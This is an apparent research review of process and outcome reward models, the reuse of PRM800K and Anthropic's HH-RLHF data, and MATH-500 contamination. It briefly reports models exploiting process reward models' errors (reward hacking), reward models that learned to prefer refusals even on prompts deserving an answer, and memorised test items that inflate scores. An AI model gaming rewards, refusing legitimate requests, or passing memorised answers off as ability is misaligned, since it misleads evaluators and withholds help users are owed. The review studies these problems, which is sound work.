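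Their correction divides a step's soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the completer solves the problem half the time, and three of eight continuations from a step succeed, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75. They also used soft labels for the steps just before the apparent error, where the real error often is. A model of only 1.5 billion parameters could then label 101,000 samples well enough to match PRM800K. With more samples, including some from larger completers, the reward model reached an F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 from human labels.

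Xie and colleagues addressed repaired errors more directly. They used another language model to check every successful continuation and discarded those in which a later step corrected the step being tested. In the train-ticket example, this would remove the two continuations that changed 16 to 18, and the label would become "wrong". Then, over several rounds, they trained a PRM and replaced any label that differed greatly from the PRM's score with that score. The filter raised F1 on ProcessBench from 30.4 to 44.3, and the repeated training raised it to 57.4.

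That total is again just above PRM800K's, but the gain is uneven. The noise-aware model leads by almost ten points on GSM8K. It trails the model trained on human labels on OlympiadBench (44.1 against 50.7) and Omni-MATH (42.8 against 44.3). Nearly three years after OpenAI's labellers finished, their labels still gave better results than this method on the hardest problems, where a completer fails most often.

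Steps are harder to label when a model uses tools. Suppose an agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, has to find out why a shop's sales fell. It queries a database for a column that doesn't exist, reads the error message and learns the right name. Under PRM800K's rules, the query would probably get −1 and labelling would stop there, even though the failed query was a quick way to make progress. Monte Carlo labelling would avoid this, but if the agent could change the data, every continuation would need a fresh copy of the database. The method also needs a known answer, which many business questions don't have. DeepSeek's complaint that steps are hard to define applies more strongly here than in algebra.

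### Does process still beat outcome?

Human step labels clearly kept their value for finding mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter PRM and an ORM of the same size on ProcessBench. The PRM scored 78.3 and the ORM 38.9. The two models had different training data, so the comparison is less controlled than OpenAI's small-model experiments, but a 39-point gap is very large.

The process reward model (PRM) has almost lost its advantage over the outcome reward model (ORM) in choosing an answer. With eight solutions per problem from a small Qwen model, the PRM chose a right answer 69.3% of the time and the ORM 68.9%. With solutions from a larger model, the PRM scored 70.7% and the ORM 70.8%. With 64 solutions from the small model, on a somewhat different set of tests, the ORM led 60.5% to 59.2%.

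This is partly because the Qwen study had less room for improvement. In OpenAI's experiment, the PRM added nearly nine points to majority voting. In the Qwen study, majority voting over eight solutions already solved 87.1% of the MATH problems, and only 92.0% had a correct solution among the eight, so even a perfect reward model would have added less than five points.

Process supervision has become less favored as the main training reward wherever a program can check the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) calls naively relying on process reward models (PRMs) for this reward "problematic", because models exploit the PRMs' systematic errors. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) also rates outcome rewards as harder to hack, because they are based on known answers, and warns that PRMs can reward long but empty steps. It still credits PRMs with showing which part of a solution deserves the reward,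 so step scores can supplement an answer check.

OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini, prompted only to look for the first error in a solution, scored 87.9 on ProcessBench, well above the best specialised PRM in the Qwen study. This method takes far more computing than one pass through a small reward model, but a group with enough computing power may no longer need step labels for training, whether from people or from programs.

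Researchers still need some human step labels for testing. *StepWiser* (2025), which trains step judges on labels derived from checked final answers, describes human labelling on PRM800K's scale as generally infeasible for larger and harder datasets. But automatically produced labels still need an independent check. In January 2026, Xie and colleagues used human labels published by OpenAI to show that a third or more of the Monte Carlo labels were wrong.

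## Does overlap between training and test data undermine results?

Human step labels are still useful for testing, and many papers also test on Anthropic's comparisons. But a test score means little if the model has already been trained on the same material. Sometimes a developer trains on the test questions themselves. In other cases, the training and test questions differ but come from the same people, so a shortcut that works on one set also works on the other. Sometimes the questions have been on the public web for years, and the company that built the underlying model collected them with the rest of its training data. Researchers use the term *contamination* for test material ending up in the training data.

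### A training set that contains most of the test

MATH officially has 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. As OpenAI collected more labels, its labellers had to mark several solutions to the same training problem, and Lightman and colleagues worried about over-fitting to those 7,500. So they moved 4,500 test problems into the training set, bringing it to 12,000, and tested only on the remaining 500. They picked the 500 at random and checked that the mix of subjects and difficulty matched the full test.

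This was sound practice for OpenAI, but it set a trap for everyone else. Suppose someone trains a model on PRM800K and then tests it on all 5,000 official test problems. Nine in ten of them are in the training data, so

score = 0.9 × accuracy on familiar problems + 0.1 × accuracy on new problems

If 90% of the test problems also appear in the training data, a model that solves 80% of those and 60% of the new ones scores 78% overall. Its accuracy on new problems is only 60%, but a reader who saw just the 78% would have no reason to suspect it was inflated.

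The size of the error depends on what the model learns from PRM800K. A reward model could learn that the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000 is 40,000, and then give a high score to any solution that ends in 40,000. But only about 14% of the solutions in PRM800K end in the right answer, which limits how much it can learn this way. The risk is greater for a model that learns to write solutions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) fine-tuned models partly on correct solutions from PRM800K, which gives them complete worked answers to memorise. It avoided overlap by keeping OpenAI's 500 problems for the final test and another 500 for choosing settings, and training on the other 11,500.

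Papers that describe their split in detail tend to handle overlap correctly. The risk is greater when someone later reuses a dataset without knowing where its problems came from. For example, *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) built a set of automatic step labels called Epic50k from 3,500 of OpenAI's 12,000 training problems. Probably about 1,300 of those 3,500 are official MATH test problems. Anyone who trains on Epic50k therefore also has to avoid evaluating on the official MATH test, which isn't clear from the dataset's name.

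Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench partly from MATH problems, some of which also appear in PRM800K. Before training their own reward model on PRM800K, they removed every sample whose problem is also in ProcessBench, so that model's success at finding errors can't come from having trained on the same problems. A reward model trained on all of PRM800K before ProcessBench came out would have seen those problems, so its ProcessBench score may be too high.

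The altered split can also make a comparison unfair even when nobody tests on training problems. OpenAI's training set has 12,000 problems, 60% more than the official set's 7,500. A group that trains on the larger set may do better on the same 500 test problems just because it had more training data.

MATH already had some overlap before OpenAI changed it. *Learn Beyond The Answer* (2024) found that 228 of the 5,000 test questions shared a sequence of 20 words or symbols with the original training set. At that rate, about 23 of OpenAI's 500 test questions would too. Some matches may only be standard wording. Even if all 23 are near-copies, they could raise a model's score by at most 4.6 percentage points, and only if it would otherwise have got all of them wrong.

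### How the leftover problems became MATH-500

OpenAI didn't set out to create a benchmark. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH-500*, the original paper called the 500 problems a representative subset of the test and didn't name them. Other researchers needed a test that didn't overlap with PRM800K's training data, and *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* was calling the subset "MATH500" by March 2024. It then spread as a separate download, which was convenient even for people who didn't need step labels, since running 500 problems takes a tenth as much compute as running 5,000.

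The name MATH-500 has since been used loosely. *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization* (2026) refers to the "original 7,500-problem Math-500 training set", although MATH-500 has only 500 problems and no training set. The experiment uses OpenAI's split correctly, but a reader who took the description literally could download the wrong file and train on the test set.

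With so few problems, luck matters. If a model's true accuracy is p and the test has n randomly chosen problems, about 95% of scores will fall within

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

of p. For an accuracy of 78% on 500 problems, this margin is 3.6 percentage points. On the full 5,000 it would be 1.1. If two models are both near 78% and their errors are unrelated, the margin for the *difference* between them is about 5 points. Two models that take the same test often fail on the same hard problems, which makes the real margin smaller, but a paper needs to publish its problem-by-problem results for anyone to work it out.

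OpenAI's main result passes this check. Its process reward model (PRM) beat its outcome reward model (ORM) by 5.8 points, just outside the margin of 5.3 for unrelated errors at those scores. Some later findings are less certain. After reinforcement learning in the *Math-Shepherd* experiment, a reward model scored 41.1% and majority voting scored 42.3%, a difference of six problems that could easily be luck. A reward model trained on PRM800K also chose worse solutions than one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels (71.2% against 75.8%), but this finding is uncertain without the problem-by-problem results.

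Liquid AI has each model attempt every MATH-500 problem five times, which gives 2,500 answers. This averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but the score still depends on which 500 problems OpenAI happened to draw.

MATH-500 no longer measures much for the strongest models. In Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, GPT-5 leads with 99.4% and two other models follow with 99.2%, a gap equivalent to one problem.

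### The same crowdworkers on both sides

Anthropic's two releases came from the same red-teaming work, so a study that trains on one and tests on the other may test on conversations from its own training data. Bai and colleagues use "harmlessness" and "red-teaming" to name the same dataset. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness reward model on comparisons from attacks on the largest prompted model. Anthropic states in its file guide that all the harmless pairs come from its 52-billion-parameter base models, which are context-distilled versions of that prompted model.

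The counts are also consistent with this. The harmless half of the HH data has 44,849 pairs, including the test pairs, and the red-team release has 17,739 attacks on the largest prompted model. That is about 2.5 pairs per attack, which is plausible given that most attacks lasted one to four turns and each turn produced one comparison.

All this makes a large overlap very likely, but it doesn't give a count. Both files are public, so anyone could count the matches with a text search, even though the pairs have no conversation numbers. The rejected side of a harmless pair should match the opening of a red-team transcript word for word, because the worker's more harmful pick is the "rejected" reply in the HH data.

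Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) is a useful case because they tested on both related and unrelated data. They trained three open models with DPO on the harmless half of the HH data. They looked for the neurons (units inside the network) whose activity had changed most, and copied the activity of about 5% of them into the models as they were before DPO. A cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project scored the responses, and lower scores meant safer responses.

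The table shows how much the average cost score fell after DPO, and what share of that fall copying the neurons alone produced. The shares are calculated from the published scores. Each cell lists values for Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, in that order.

| Test prompts | Fall in cost score after DPO | Share from copied neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's red-team transcripts | 8.9, 6.1, 4.3 | 104%, 87%, 67% |
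| BeaverTails (many prompts from those transcripts) | 9.4, 5.9, 5.4 | 102%, 97%, 81% |
| HarmBench | 16.0, 9.8, 12.9 | 81%, 82%, 71% |
| JailBreakLLMs | 14.5, 8.4, 9.0 | 80%, 74%, 77% |

DPO helped more on the bottom two rows than on the others, partly because the models started out less safe on those prompts. If it had only taught the models to handle familiar attacks, it would have helped little there. So the overlap doesn't undermine the claim that training on Anthropic's pairs makes models safer against other people's attacks.

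The paper's headline figure is less reliable. Chen and colleagues report that copying the neurons restores 90% of the safety performance on BeaverTails. On HarmBench and JailBreakLLMs, the copied neurons account for between 71% and 82% of the improvement. These two collections may contain harder attacks, so the drop doesn't prove that overlap inflated the 90%. But the lower figures better indicate how the method would do on new attacks. The judge isn't fully independent either, since the first round of *Safe RLHF* also used prompts from Anthropic's transcripts.

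Removing shared conversations would solve only part of the problem. A few dozen workers wrote most of the red-team attacks, and some used templates, so a random split will put near-identical attacks in both the training and test sets. Even attacks with no wording in common reflect the same few people's ideas about how to provoke a chatbot. A model that learns to refuse whenever a message mentions a religion may do well on other messages from these workers but badly on messages from ordinary users.

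Each red-team transcript has an anonymous worker number, so a researcher can keep some workers out of the training data and test only on their attacks. This is a good remedy for overlap, but researchers can't apply it directly to the HH pairs, which have no worker numbers.

Scores on the HH test pairs measure how well a model predicts the choices of the same workers who made the training pairs, and many of those labels are noisy. The scores are fine for comparing two training methods on the same data, which is how most papers on DPO and its variants use them, but they are weak evidence that a model is helpful or harmless in general. Sometimes the test pairs also end up in the training data, as some apparently did for Llama 2.

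Benchmarks for reward models have gradually moved away from these older test sets. RewardBench (Lambert et al., 2024) put Anthropic's helpful test pairs in a separate group with other earlier datasets and gave that group half the weight of its other categories in the overall score. RewardBench 2 (2025) mostly uses new prompts written by people instead of prompts from existing benchmarks, so a model is less likely to score well just because its training data contained the questions.

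Safety classifiers face a wider version of the problem because several datasets with other names reuse Anthropic's prompts. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) tests its classifier on responses from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and Aegis 2.0, among others. It traces the BeaverTails prompts to HH-RLHF, while the BeaverTails paper credits the red-team transcripts. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that Aegis 2.0 also takes prompts from HH-RLHF. Good scores on all three are therefore not fully independent evidence, since they partly reflect how well the classifier handles what a few hundred American crowdworkers typed in 2021 and 2022. The tests still have some value because the responses and labels in these datasets are new.

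### Test questions in the pretraining data

A researcher who follows OpenAI's split exactly can still get a misleading score, because the language model may have been trained on the test problems before the researcher downloaded it. Lightman and colleagues raised this possibility about their own work. People discuss MATH problems in several places online, so GPT-4's pretraining data probably included some of them. The team used string matching to try to remove MATH problems from the additional mathematical text they trained on, but they could not rule out reworded copies.

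"Let's Verify Step by Step" gives reasonable grounds for thinking that overlap between its test problems and the pretraining data didn't affect its conclusions. The process reward model (PRM) succeeded on problems that the generator rarely solved, which would be strange if the generator had memorised the answers. Any contamination should also have helped the PRM and the outcome reward model (ORM) about equally. The best evidence is that the PRM also outperformed the ORM on exam questions too new to be in the pretraining data.

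Test problems can enter pretraining data in many ways. *MathPile* (2023), which describes a collection of mathematical text for pretraining, found MATH questions in textbooks, because both drew on the same competitions. It found more in OpenWebMath, a public collection of web pages. OpenAI's release may be another route, because it put up to 930,000 solutions to the 500 test problems on a public website. Nobody has shown that any company trained on those files.

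The question became pressing in 2025, when several papers reported that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models got much better at MATH-500 after reinforcement learning with rewards unrelated to whether their answers were correct. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues found that even random rewards raised scores. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. Either Qwen's mathematical ability was so strong that almost any training could bring it out, or Qwen had memorised test problems.

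Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for memorisation by giving a model the first 60% of each problem, letting it continue with its most likely words, and checking whether it reproduced the remaining 40% exactly. In one case the prompt stopped after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks when 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and then gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 produced a different problem.

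| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6% | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 43.6% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of problems that each model completed word for word. The drop from AIME 2024 to AIME 2025 is especially informative because the two exams have the same style. A model that was just good at predicting how competition problems end should have completed some of the newer ones. The first row is hard to explain unless MATH-500 was in the training data.

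The two Qwen3 rows suggest that the test can miss contamination. Qwen3-14B was trained from Qwen3-14B-Base, so it started with whatever the base model had memorised, yet its completion rate is close to Llama's. Training as an assistant probably makes a model less likely to continue a half-finished question. A high completion rate is still strong evidence of contamination, but a low rate from a chat model doesn't rule it out.

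Wu and colleagues also checked how often a model gave the right answer to a truncated problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did so 53.6% of the time and Llama3.1-8B only 2.4%, a contrast they emphasise. But that version of Llama solved just 1.6% of the complete problems, so it could hardly have done well on truncated ones. The instruction-trained Llama is a fairer comparison, and the gap between it and Qwen is smaller but still large. This Llama solved 15.0% of the truncated problems and 43.6% of the complete ones, against 53.6% and 72.2% for Qwen.

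### Why random rewards seemed to work

Part of the improvement under random rewards came from learning the chat format, not from memorized test questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 72.2% on MATH-500 when given only the question, but 50.6% when the question came in the standard chat format, which the base model had not learned to use. Reinforcement learning could therefore add about 20 points just by getting the model used to the format. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only returned Qwen to the score it had without the chat format.

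They also explain how random rewards could strengthen memorised answers. The usual training algorithm limits each update, typically keeping a token's probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. With random rewards, increases and decreases would mostly cancel, except at those limits, where the algorithm pulls the probability back. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.4 and 0.6, and their effects balance. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit has an effect, and it raises the probability. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely, and the tokens of a memorised answer are already very likely.

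To separate memory from ability, the researchers wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems of any length, which no model could have memorised. The answers often have long decimals, so they gave partial credit. If a is the model's answer and b the true one,

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

If the correct answer is 50, an answer of 50.5 earns a reward of 1 − 0.25 − 0.005, or about 0.75. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards did not reliably improve its performance, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined it.

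Wu and colleagues conclude that this rules out mathematical ability as the explanation for the gains on MATH-500. That goes a little too far, because their new problems are not only unfamiliar but also long arithmetic problems instead of competition questions, and the reward gives partial marks. Shao and colleagues suggested instead that training with random rewards brings out useful habits Qwen already has, such as reasoning in computer code. Those habits might help with competition questions but do little for long arithmetic. New competition questions would have been a better test, though AIME 2025 has only 30. Contamination is well established and probably accounts for much of the apparent effect of random rewards, but the experiment doesn't show that it accounts for all of it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) has since examined how such training activates memorised answers inside the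 model.

Later work suggests that model families other than Qwen may also be contaminated. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gave models a contamination score on MATH. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9%, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct 51.2% and Falcon3-3B-Instruct 70.8%, compared with 14.8% for Pythia-1.4B, an older model that served as the baseline. The newer models are also much better at mathematics than Pythia, which may account for part of the difference. Even so, contamination could still affect a result that holds for both Qwen and Llama.

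Overlap most undermines claims that a model learned mathematics from random or self-generated rewards, if those claims rest on Qwen2.5 and MATH-500. Comparisons between reward models are less vulnerable, because the reward models choose from the same solutions. But contamination can hide a real difference between them. If a generator has memorised the answer, nearly all its solutions will agree, and no reward model can improve on a majority vote. This may be one reason why process reward models added so little to majority voting in Alibaba's own study.

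### Which precautions work?

The easiest precaution is to search the training data for the test questions. This catches plain copies, which are common. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) compared MATH-500 with six datasets for training reasoning models, counting two problems as the same if their text was more than 90% similar. Most of the datasets contained some MATH-500 problems; the exception was DeepMath-103K itself.

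One of the six was DAPO-17K. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) takes 8,000 prompts from that dataset for reinforcement learning and tests on MATH-500. The paper's appendix correctly explains that PRM800K and MATH-500 are separate by construction, but it says only that the reinforcement-learning prompts come from a public training set, which doesn't rule out overlap between those prompts and MATH-500.

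The results of a text search depend heavily on how it defines a match. "What is the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000?" and "Find the largest whole number that divides both 20! and 200,000" are the same problem but share no long run of words. With 18! in place of 20!, the first question looks almost identical to the original but has a different answer, 8,000. A search can therefore miss a real copy and flag a harmless one. *SRPO* (2026) searched its training data for runs of eight tokens from MATH-500 and flagged three of the 500 problems, all because of stock phrases. Leaving them out lowered the score from 81.2% to 81.0%. Three is surprisingly few for such short sequences. The search covered only the data for the last stage of training, not Qwen3's pretraining data.

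Changing the test problems works better than searching the training data for them, because it doesn't require access to that data. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) pretrained models of several sizes on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. The contaminated models did better on the original problems, but the advantage disappeared when the problems were reworded or given different numbers, however many copies the model had trained on. Because the researchers controlled the contamination, this is much stronger evidence than an audit of a finished model. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* found something similar for GSM8K, where a small change to the text reduced every model's contamination score to zero.

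A sensible minimum for anyone testing with OpenAI's data is to use only the 500 held-out problems, report the margin of error, and repeat the test with the problems reworded or their numbers changed. Questions written after the model's release are even better, but each set stays new only briefly.

These audits cover only mathematics, but safety tests need the same care. Anthropic's pairs and transcripts have been on the web since 2022. A completion test would suit them well, because a model is unlikely to finish a crowdworker's rambling message word for word by chance. A model that had memorised the attacks could learn to refuse those particular messages and remain easy to provoke with new ones. Until someone runs that test on the models in question, a low rate of harmful answers to Anthropic's old attacks is weak evidence of how a model would handle new attacks.

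## Did outside research stay tied to one lab's methods?

Other groups' datasets and tests still include Anthropic's prompts from 2021 and 2022. Supporters of the lock-in view see this as part of a larger problem, that outsiders adopted one company's idea of alignment along with its data. Their argument combines three claims that need separate tests. Researchers may depend on the same *data* (the HH-RLHF pairs), the same *framing* (helpfulness against harmlessness), or the same *method* (fixed sets of pairwise choices for assistants and step-by-step labels for mathematics).

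*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents about 500,000 preference records based on a survey of people's values. The dataset doesn't reuse Anthropic's comparisons or sort its records into helpful and harmless. But each record still pairs a preferred response with a rejected one, so it suits the same training methods as HH-RLHF.

### From HH-RLHF to UltraFeedback and beyond

Nobody seems to have published a year-by-year count of which preference datasets researchers use. The order of release is easier to establish, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), from NVIDIA, gives release dates for most of the main datasets.

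| Released | Dataset | Who wrote the responses | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | HH-RLHF | Anthropic's models | Crowdworkers |
| By 2023 | Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) | Reddit users | Reddit users, by voting |
| April 2023 | OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers |
| October 2023 | UltraFeedback | A pool of 17 models | GPT-4 |
| November 2023 | Nectar | Various models | GPT-4 |
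| 2024 | HelpSteer2 | Language models | People, on five qualities |
| July 2026 | PLURAL | A language-model pipeline | Nobody directly; derived from survey answers |

UltraFeedback did the most to displace Anthropic's data. According to *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (2025), its instructions came from several existing datasets, and four randomly chosen models answered each one. GPT-4 then scored the 255,864 answers for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

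Researchers had a good reason to switch. *RLHF roundup*, in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, reported an experiment in which moving to UltraFeedback added 2.9 points to a model's score. Then changing the training algorithm to PPO, with the same data, added another 1.2, so in that set-up the better data raised the score more than twice as much as the new algorithm did.

The field then became dependent on UltraFeedback instead. In *Tülu 3*, a post about a family of open models released in November 2024, Lambert complained that the open community had relied "for too long" mostly on this one dataset, with only about 60,000 samples. UltraFeedback wasn't Anthropic's, but its judge was an OpenAI model, which is a different kind of dependence on a company and brings its own legal problems. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues point out that the providers of models such as GPT-4 restrict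 commercial use of data distilled from them. They also write, while promoting a replacement from NVIDIA, that HH-RLHF, OpenAssistant and even NVIDIA's own first HelpSteer dataset need updating as models improve.

This kind of concentration on a few datasets is normal in machine learning. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that, among language datasets that first appeared as benchmarks in 2018, as many papers used the top 22% as used all the rest. Concentration can persist even when there are many alternatives. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026) counted 647 papers since 2012 that introduced new real-world driving datasets, from nearly 50 countries, yet a few of these datasets received the overwhelming majority of citations. A preference dataset's popularity is therefore weak evidence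 that outside research became tied to its maker's methods.

Researchers still use HH-RLHF. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* reports over 28,000 monthly downloads in October 2026 and more than 501 public models trained on the dataset, compared with more than 200 models in Chehbouni and colleagues' audit. The model count is cumulative and unlikely to fall, so it is a poor guide to current use.

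### Why papers in 2026 still use the HH data

The most common reason is convenience. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* points out that people have already labelled HH-RLHF for helpfulness and harm. The paper's method, CW-PO, is meant to reduce the need for such labels. A small model learns from 30% of the human choices and labels the remaining pairs itself. A larger model then trains on those labels, and each pair counts in proportion to

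weight = 2 × (σ(score gap) − 0.5)

A pair that the small model can't separate gets a weight of 0. A gap of 1 gives 0.46 and a gap of 3 gives 0.91.

Even without the weights, the small model's labels produced better results than the human ones on the harmless pairs and on both halves together. The small model may have averaged out some of the noise in Anthropic's labels. The researchers also ran CW-PO on UltraFeedback and OpenAI's summaries, which was sensible because with only the HH data they could easily have mistaken a flaw in one dataset for a general fact about people.

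Popularity is another reason researchers use HH-RLHF. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes the dataset as high-quality and "one of the most popular datasets for LLM alignment", though auditors' findings about its labels cast doubt on the claim of quality. The paper samples 1,000 test examples from HH-RLHF and also uses SHP, PKU-SafeRLHF and Nectar.

*Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead justifies its choice of dataset by saying that it covers the varied instructions an assistant must handle. The experiment gives each of five agents 120 pairs, or 600 in all. The paper says that Anthropic collected the data for its Constitutional AI programme, though that project came later. It also says that workers judged the chosen reply "more helpful and less harmful", but the helpful and harmless pairs came from separate tasks. These mistakes probably don't affect a study of distributed training,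 but they show how researchers can keep reusing a familiar dataset without rereading its documentation, as the lock-in view predicts.

Other recent projects use Anthropic's prompts with new responses. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, presented at the database conference VLDB in 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested a system called DOTA on HH-RLHF and on UltraChat, a set of AI-written conversations. DOTA is designed for training in which the model writes several answers to each question and a reward model picks the better and worse ones. It estimates which questions the model will learn most from before the model answers them, and it cut the computation needed to about a third.

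*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training an assistant, explains its choice of prompts for a final round of reinforcement learning against an open reward model. Its developers compared HH-RLHF with two newer datasets, HelpSteer3 and a collection of votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models.

- HelpSteer3's prompts were more varied, but the reward model couldn't score answers to them reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction-following got worse.
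- The unfiltered HH prompts noticeably damaged coding and instruction-following.
- After the developers removed every example with an empty or otherwise broken response, 75,815 HH prompts remained, and they chose those.

They used none of Anthropic's responses or preference labels in training. This last round raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, a test of open-ended answers, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing.

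Four years after its release, a dataset of human preferences was useful to these developers as a source of simple questions. They chose it after trying the alternatives. Their recipe fits the open-pipeline view better than the lock-in view, because the prompts were still useful after the judgements had lost their value.

Dependence through test sets is harder to notice. AlpacaEval, a common test of assistants, combines several older test sets, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) lists HH-RLHF among them. A group that trains entirely on other data may still report a score that depends partly on what Anthropic's crowdworkers asked.

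### Is "helpful against harmless" Anthropic's framing?

The last part of Chehbouni and colleagues' audit, a survey of 100 papers that cite Bai and colleagues, provides the best evidence on framing. The auditors recorded each paper's research area, why it cited the work and whether it used the dataset. They also looked for the terms "trade-off", "balance", "tax" and "competing objectives".

Fewer than half of the papers were about safety. Most used the HH data as a benchmark for optimising towards human preferences, or cited the work as background. Half mentioned the trade-off or an "alignment tax", usually attributing it to safety itself rather than to crude objectives or poor data.

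The auditors took the papers that Google Scholar ranked as most relevant, a ranking that reflects citation counts, venue and date, among other things. They acknowledge that this may have excluded valuable papers that were older or less cited. The audit also had no comparison group. Papers on the same subjects that don't cite Bai and colleagues might describe the trade-off in the same way. If so, the dataset wouldn't be responsible.

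The survey's keywords also mix two ideas: the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, and the alignment tax, which is a loss of general ability. Bai and colleagues mostly found the opposite of a tax, since RLHF raised their larger models' scores on standard tests. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that RLHF also improved their models specialised in the programming language Python. Citing their paper as evidence of a general alignment tax therefore gets the result backwards for large models. Unlike the influence the audit describes, this error can spread among people who haven't read the paper.

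Anthropic researchers proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as goals for an assistant in 2021, before the HH dataset existed, and researchers have continued to use the phrase without relying on Anthropic's comparisons. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) keeps all three goals but doesn't use the HH pairs. It takes 20,000 training examples for helpfulness from Alpaca, 27,186 safe answers for harmlessness from BeaverTails, and questions for honesty from TruthfulQA. Some BeaverTails questions come from Anthropic's red-team transcripts, so the paper isn't fully independent of Anthropic's data. Critics often keep the framing too. *Prioritization First, Principles Second* (2025) notes that different research may class the same prompt as harmful or harmless, but it proposes interpreting the three principles according to context rather than replacing them.

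Other datasets dropped the framing entirely. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) lists four criteria for UltraFeedback and five for HelpSteer2 (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity). Neither list includes harmlessness. This counts against lock-in, but it also has a drawback for safety, because UltraFeedback, the dataset that open researchers mostly relied on for DPO, had no score for harm.

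The data and the framing are hardest to separate in research on the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* trained 54 small reward models on HH-RLHF and tested them on other benchmarks. Models trained on both the helpful and harmless halves of the dataset often did worse than those trained on one. Nearly half of the neurons associated with each goal were also associated with the other. When the researchers copied the activity of these shared neurons from the single-goal models into the mixed one, activity from the helpful model and activity from the harmless model pushed the mixed model in opposite directions. They conclude that the two goals compete for the same parts of the network.

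But those models seem to have learned little from the harmless half except to prefer refusals. On XSTest prompts that an assistant should refuse, the harmless-only reward models preferred the refusal 98.7% of the time. On prompts that sound dangerous but deserve an answer, they preferred the answer only 5.8% of the time. Refusing and answering will conflict as goals in almost any network. The study may well have found a real mechanism, but it can't show whether harmlessness as such conflicts with helpfulness, because every model learned harmlessness from the same pairs. Training another 54 models on PKU-SafeRLHF, where people judged the two qualities separately, would test this and take little compute.

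Meta found that a helpfulness model did worse than chance on Meta's own safety comparisons, so the conflict between helpfulness and safety doesn't come only from Anthropic's data. But the data probably does affect how large and how unavoidable the conflict looks.

### Who chose pairwise comparisons?

Anthropic didn't invent pairwise preference comparison, which the leading labs were already using when it released HH-RLHF. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces paired comparisons in RLHF to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues, and rankings or scores for larger groups of outputs to work from 2019 and 2022. OpenAI had released comparisons between summaries two years before HH-RLHF.

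They didn't arrive there independently, however. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, two of the six people who wrote the 2017 paper, later co-wrote Bai and colleagues' paper at Anthropic. A small group of researchers developed the technique and took it with them from company to company, so it wasn't one lab's method, but outsiders had little part in choosing it.

Compute requirements explain much of what happened next. Training on fixed pairs takes little compute because nobody has to generate new responses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) gives this as one reason for comparing datasets with DPO instead of PPO. Its other reason is the large number of public datasets in the right format, which is partly the result of a small feedback loop. DPO's popularity leads people to publish more pairs, which leads others to use DPO. This would have happened with any public pairs, so Anthropic's early release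 helped but wasn't essential.

Cost also explains why outsiders copied only part of Anthropic's methods. According to Interconnects, the open community has largely not reproduced RLHF in repeated rounds like Anthropic's, and academics work on automated "online" versions of DPO, which focus much less on the data between rounds. Researchers used the data Anthropic had released but did not follow its practice of continuing to collect more.

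A third explanation, with less evidence behind it, is that reviewers expect familiar benchmarks. Phrases like "one of the most popular datasets" seem written with a reviewer in mind, but nobody has measured how often papers are rejected for lacking an HH result. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, complains that papers on new algorithms use such different models, datasets and tests that their results can't be compared. That would be surprising if reviewers insisted on one benchmark.

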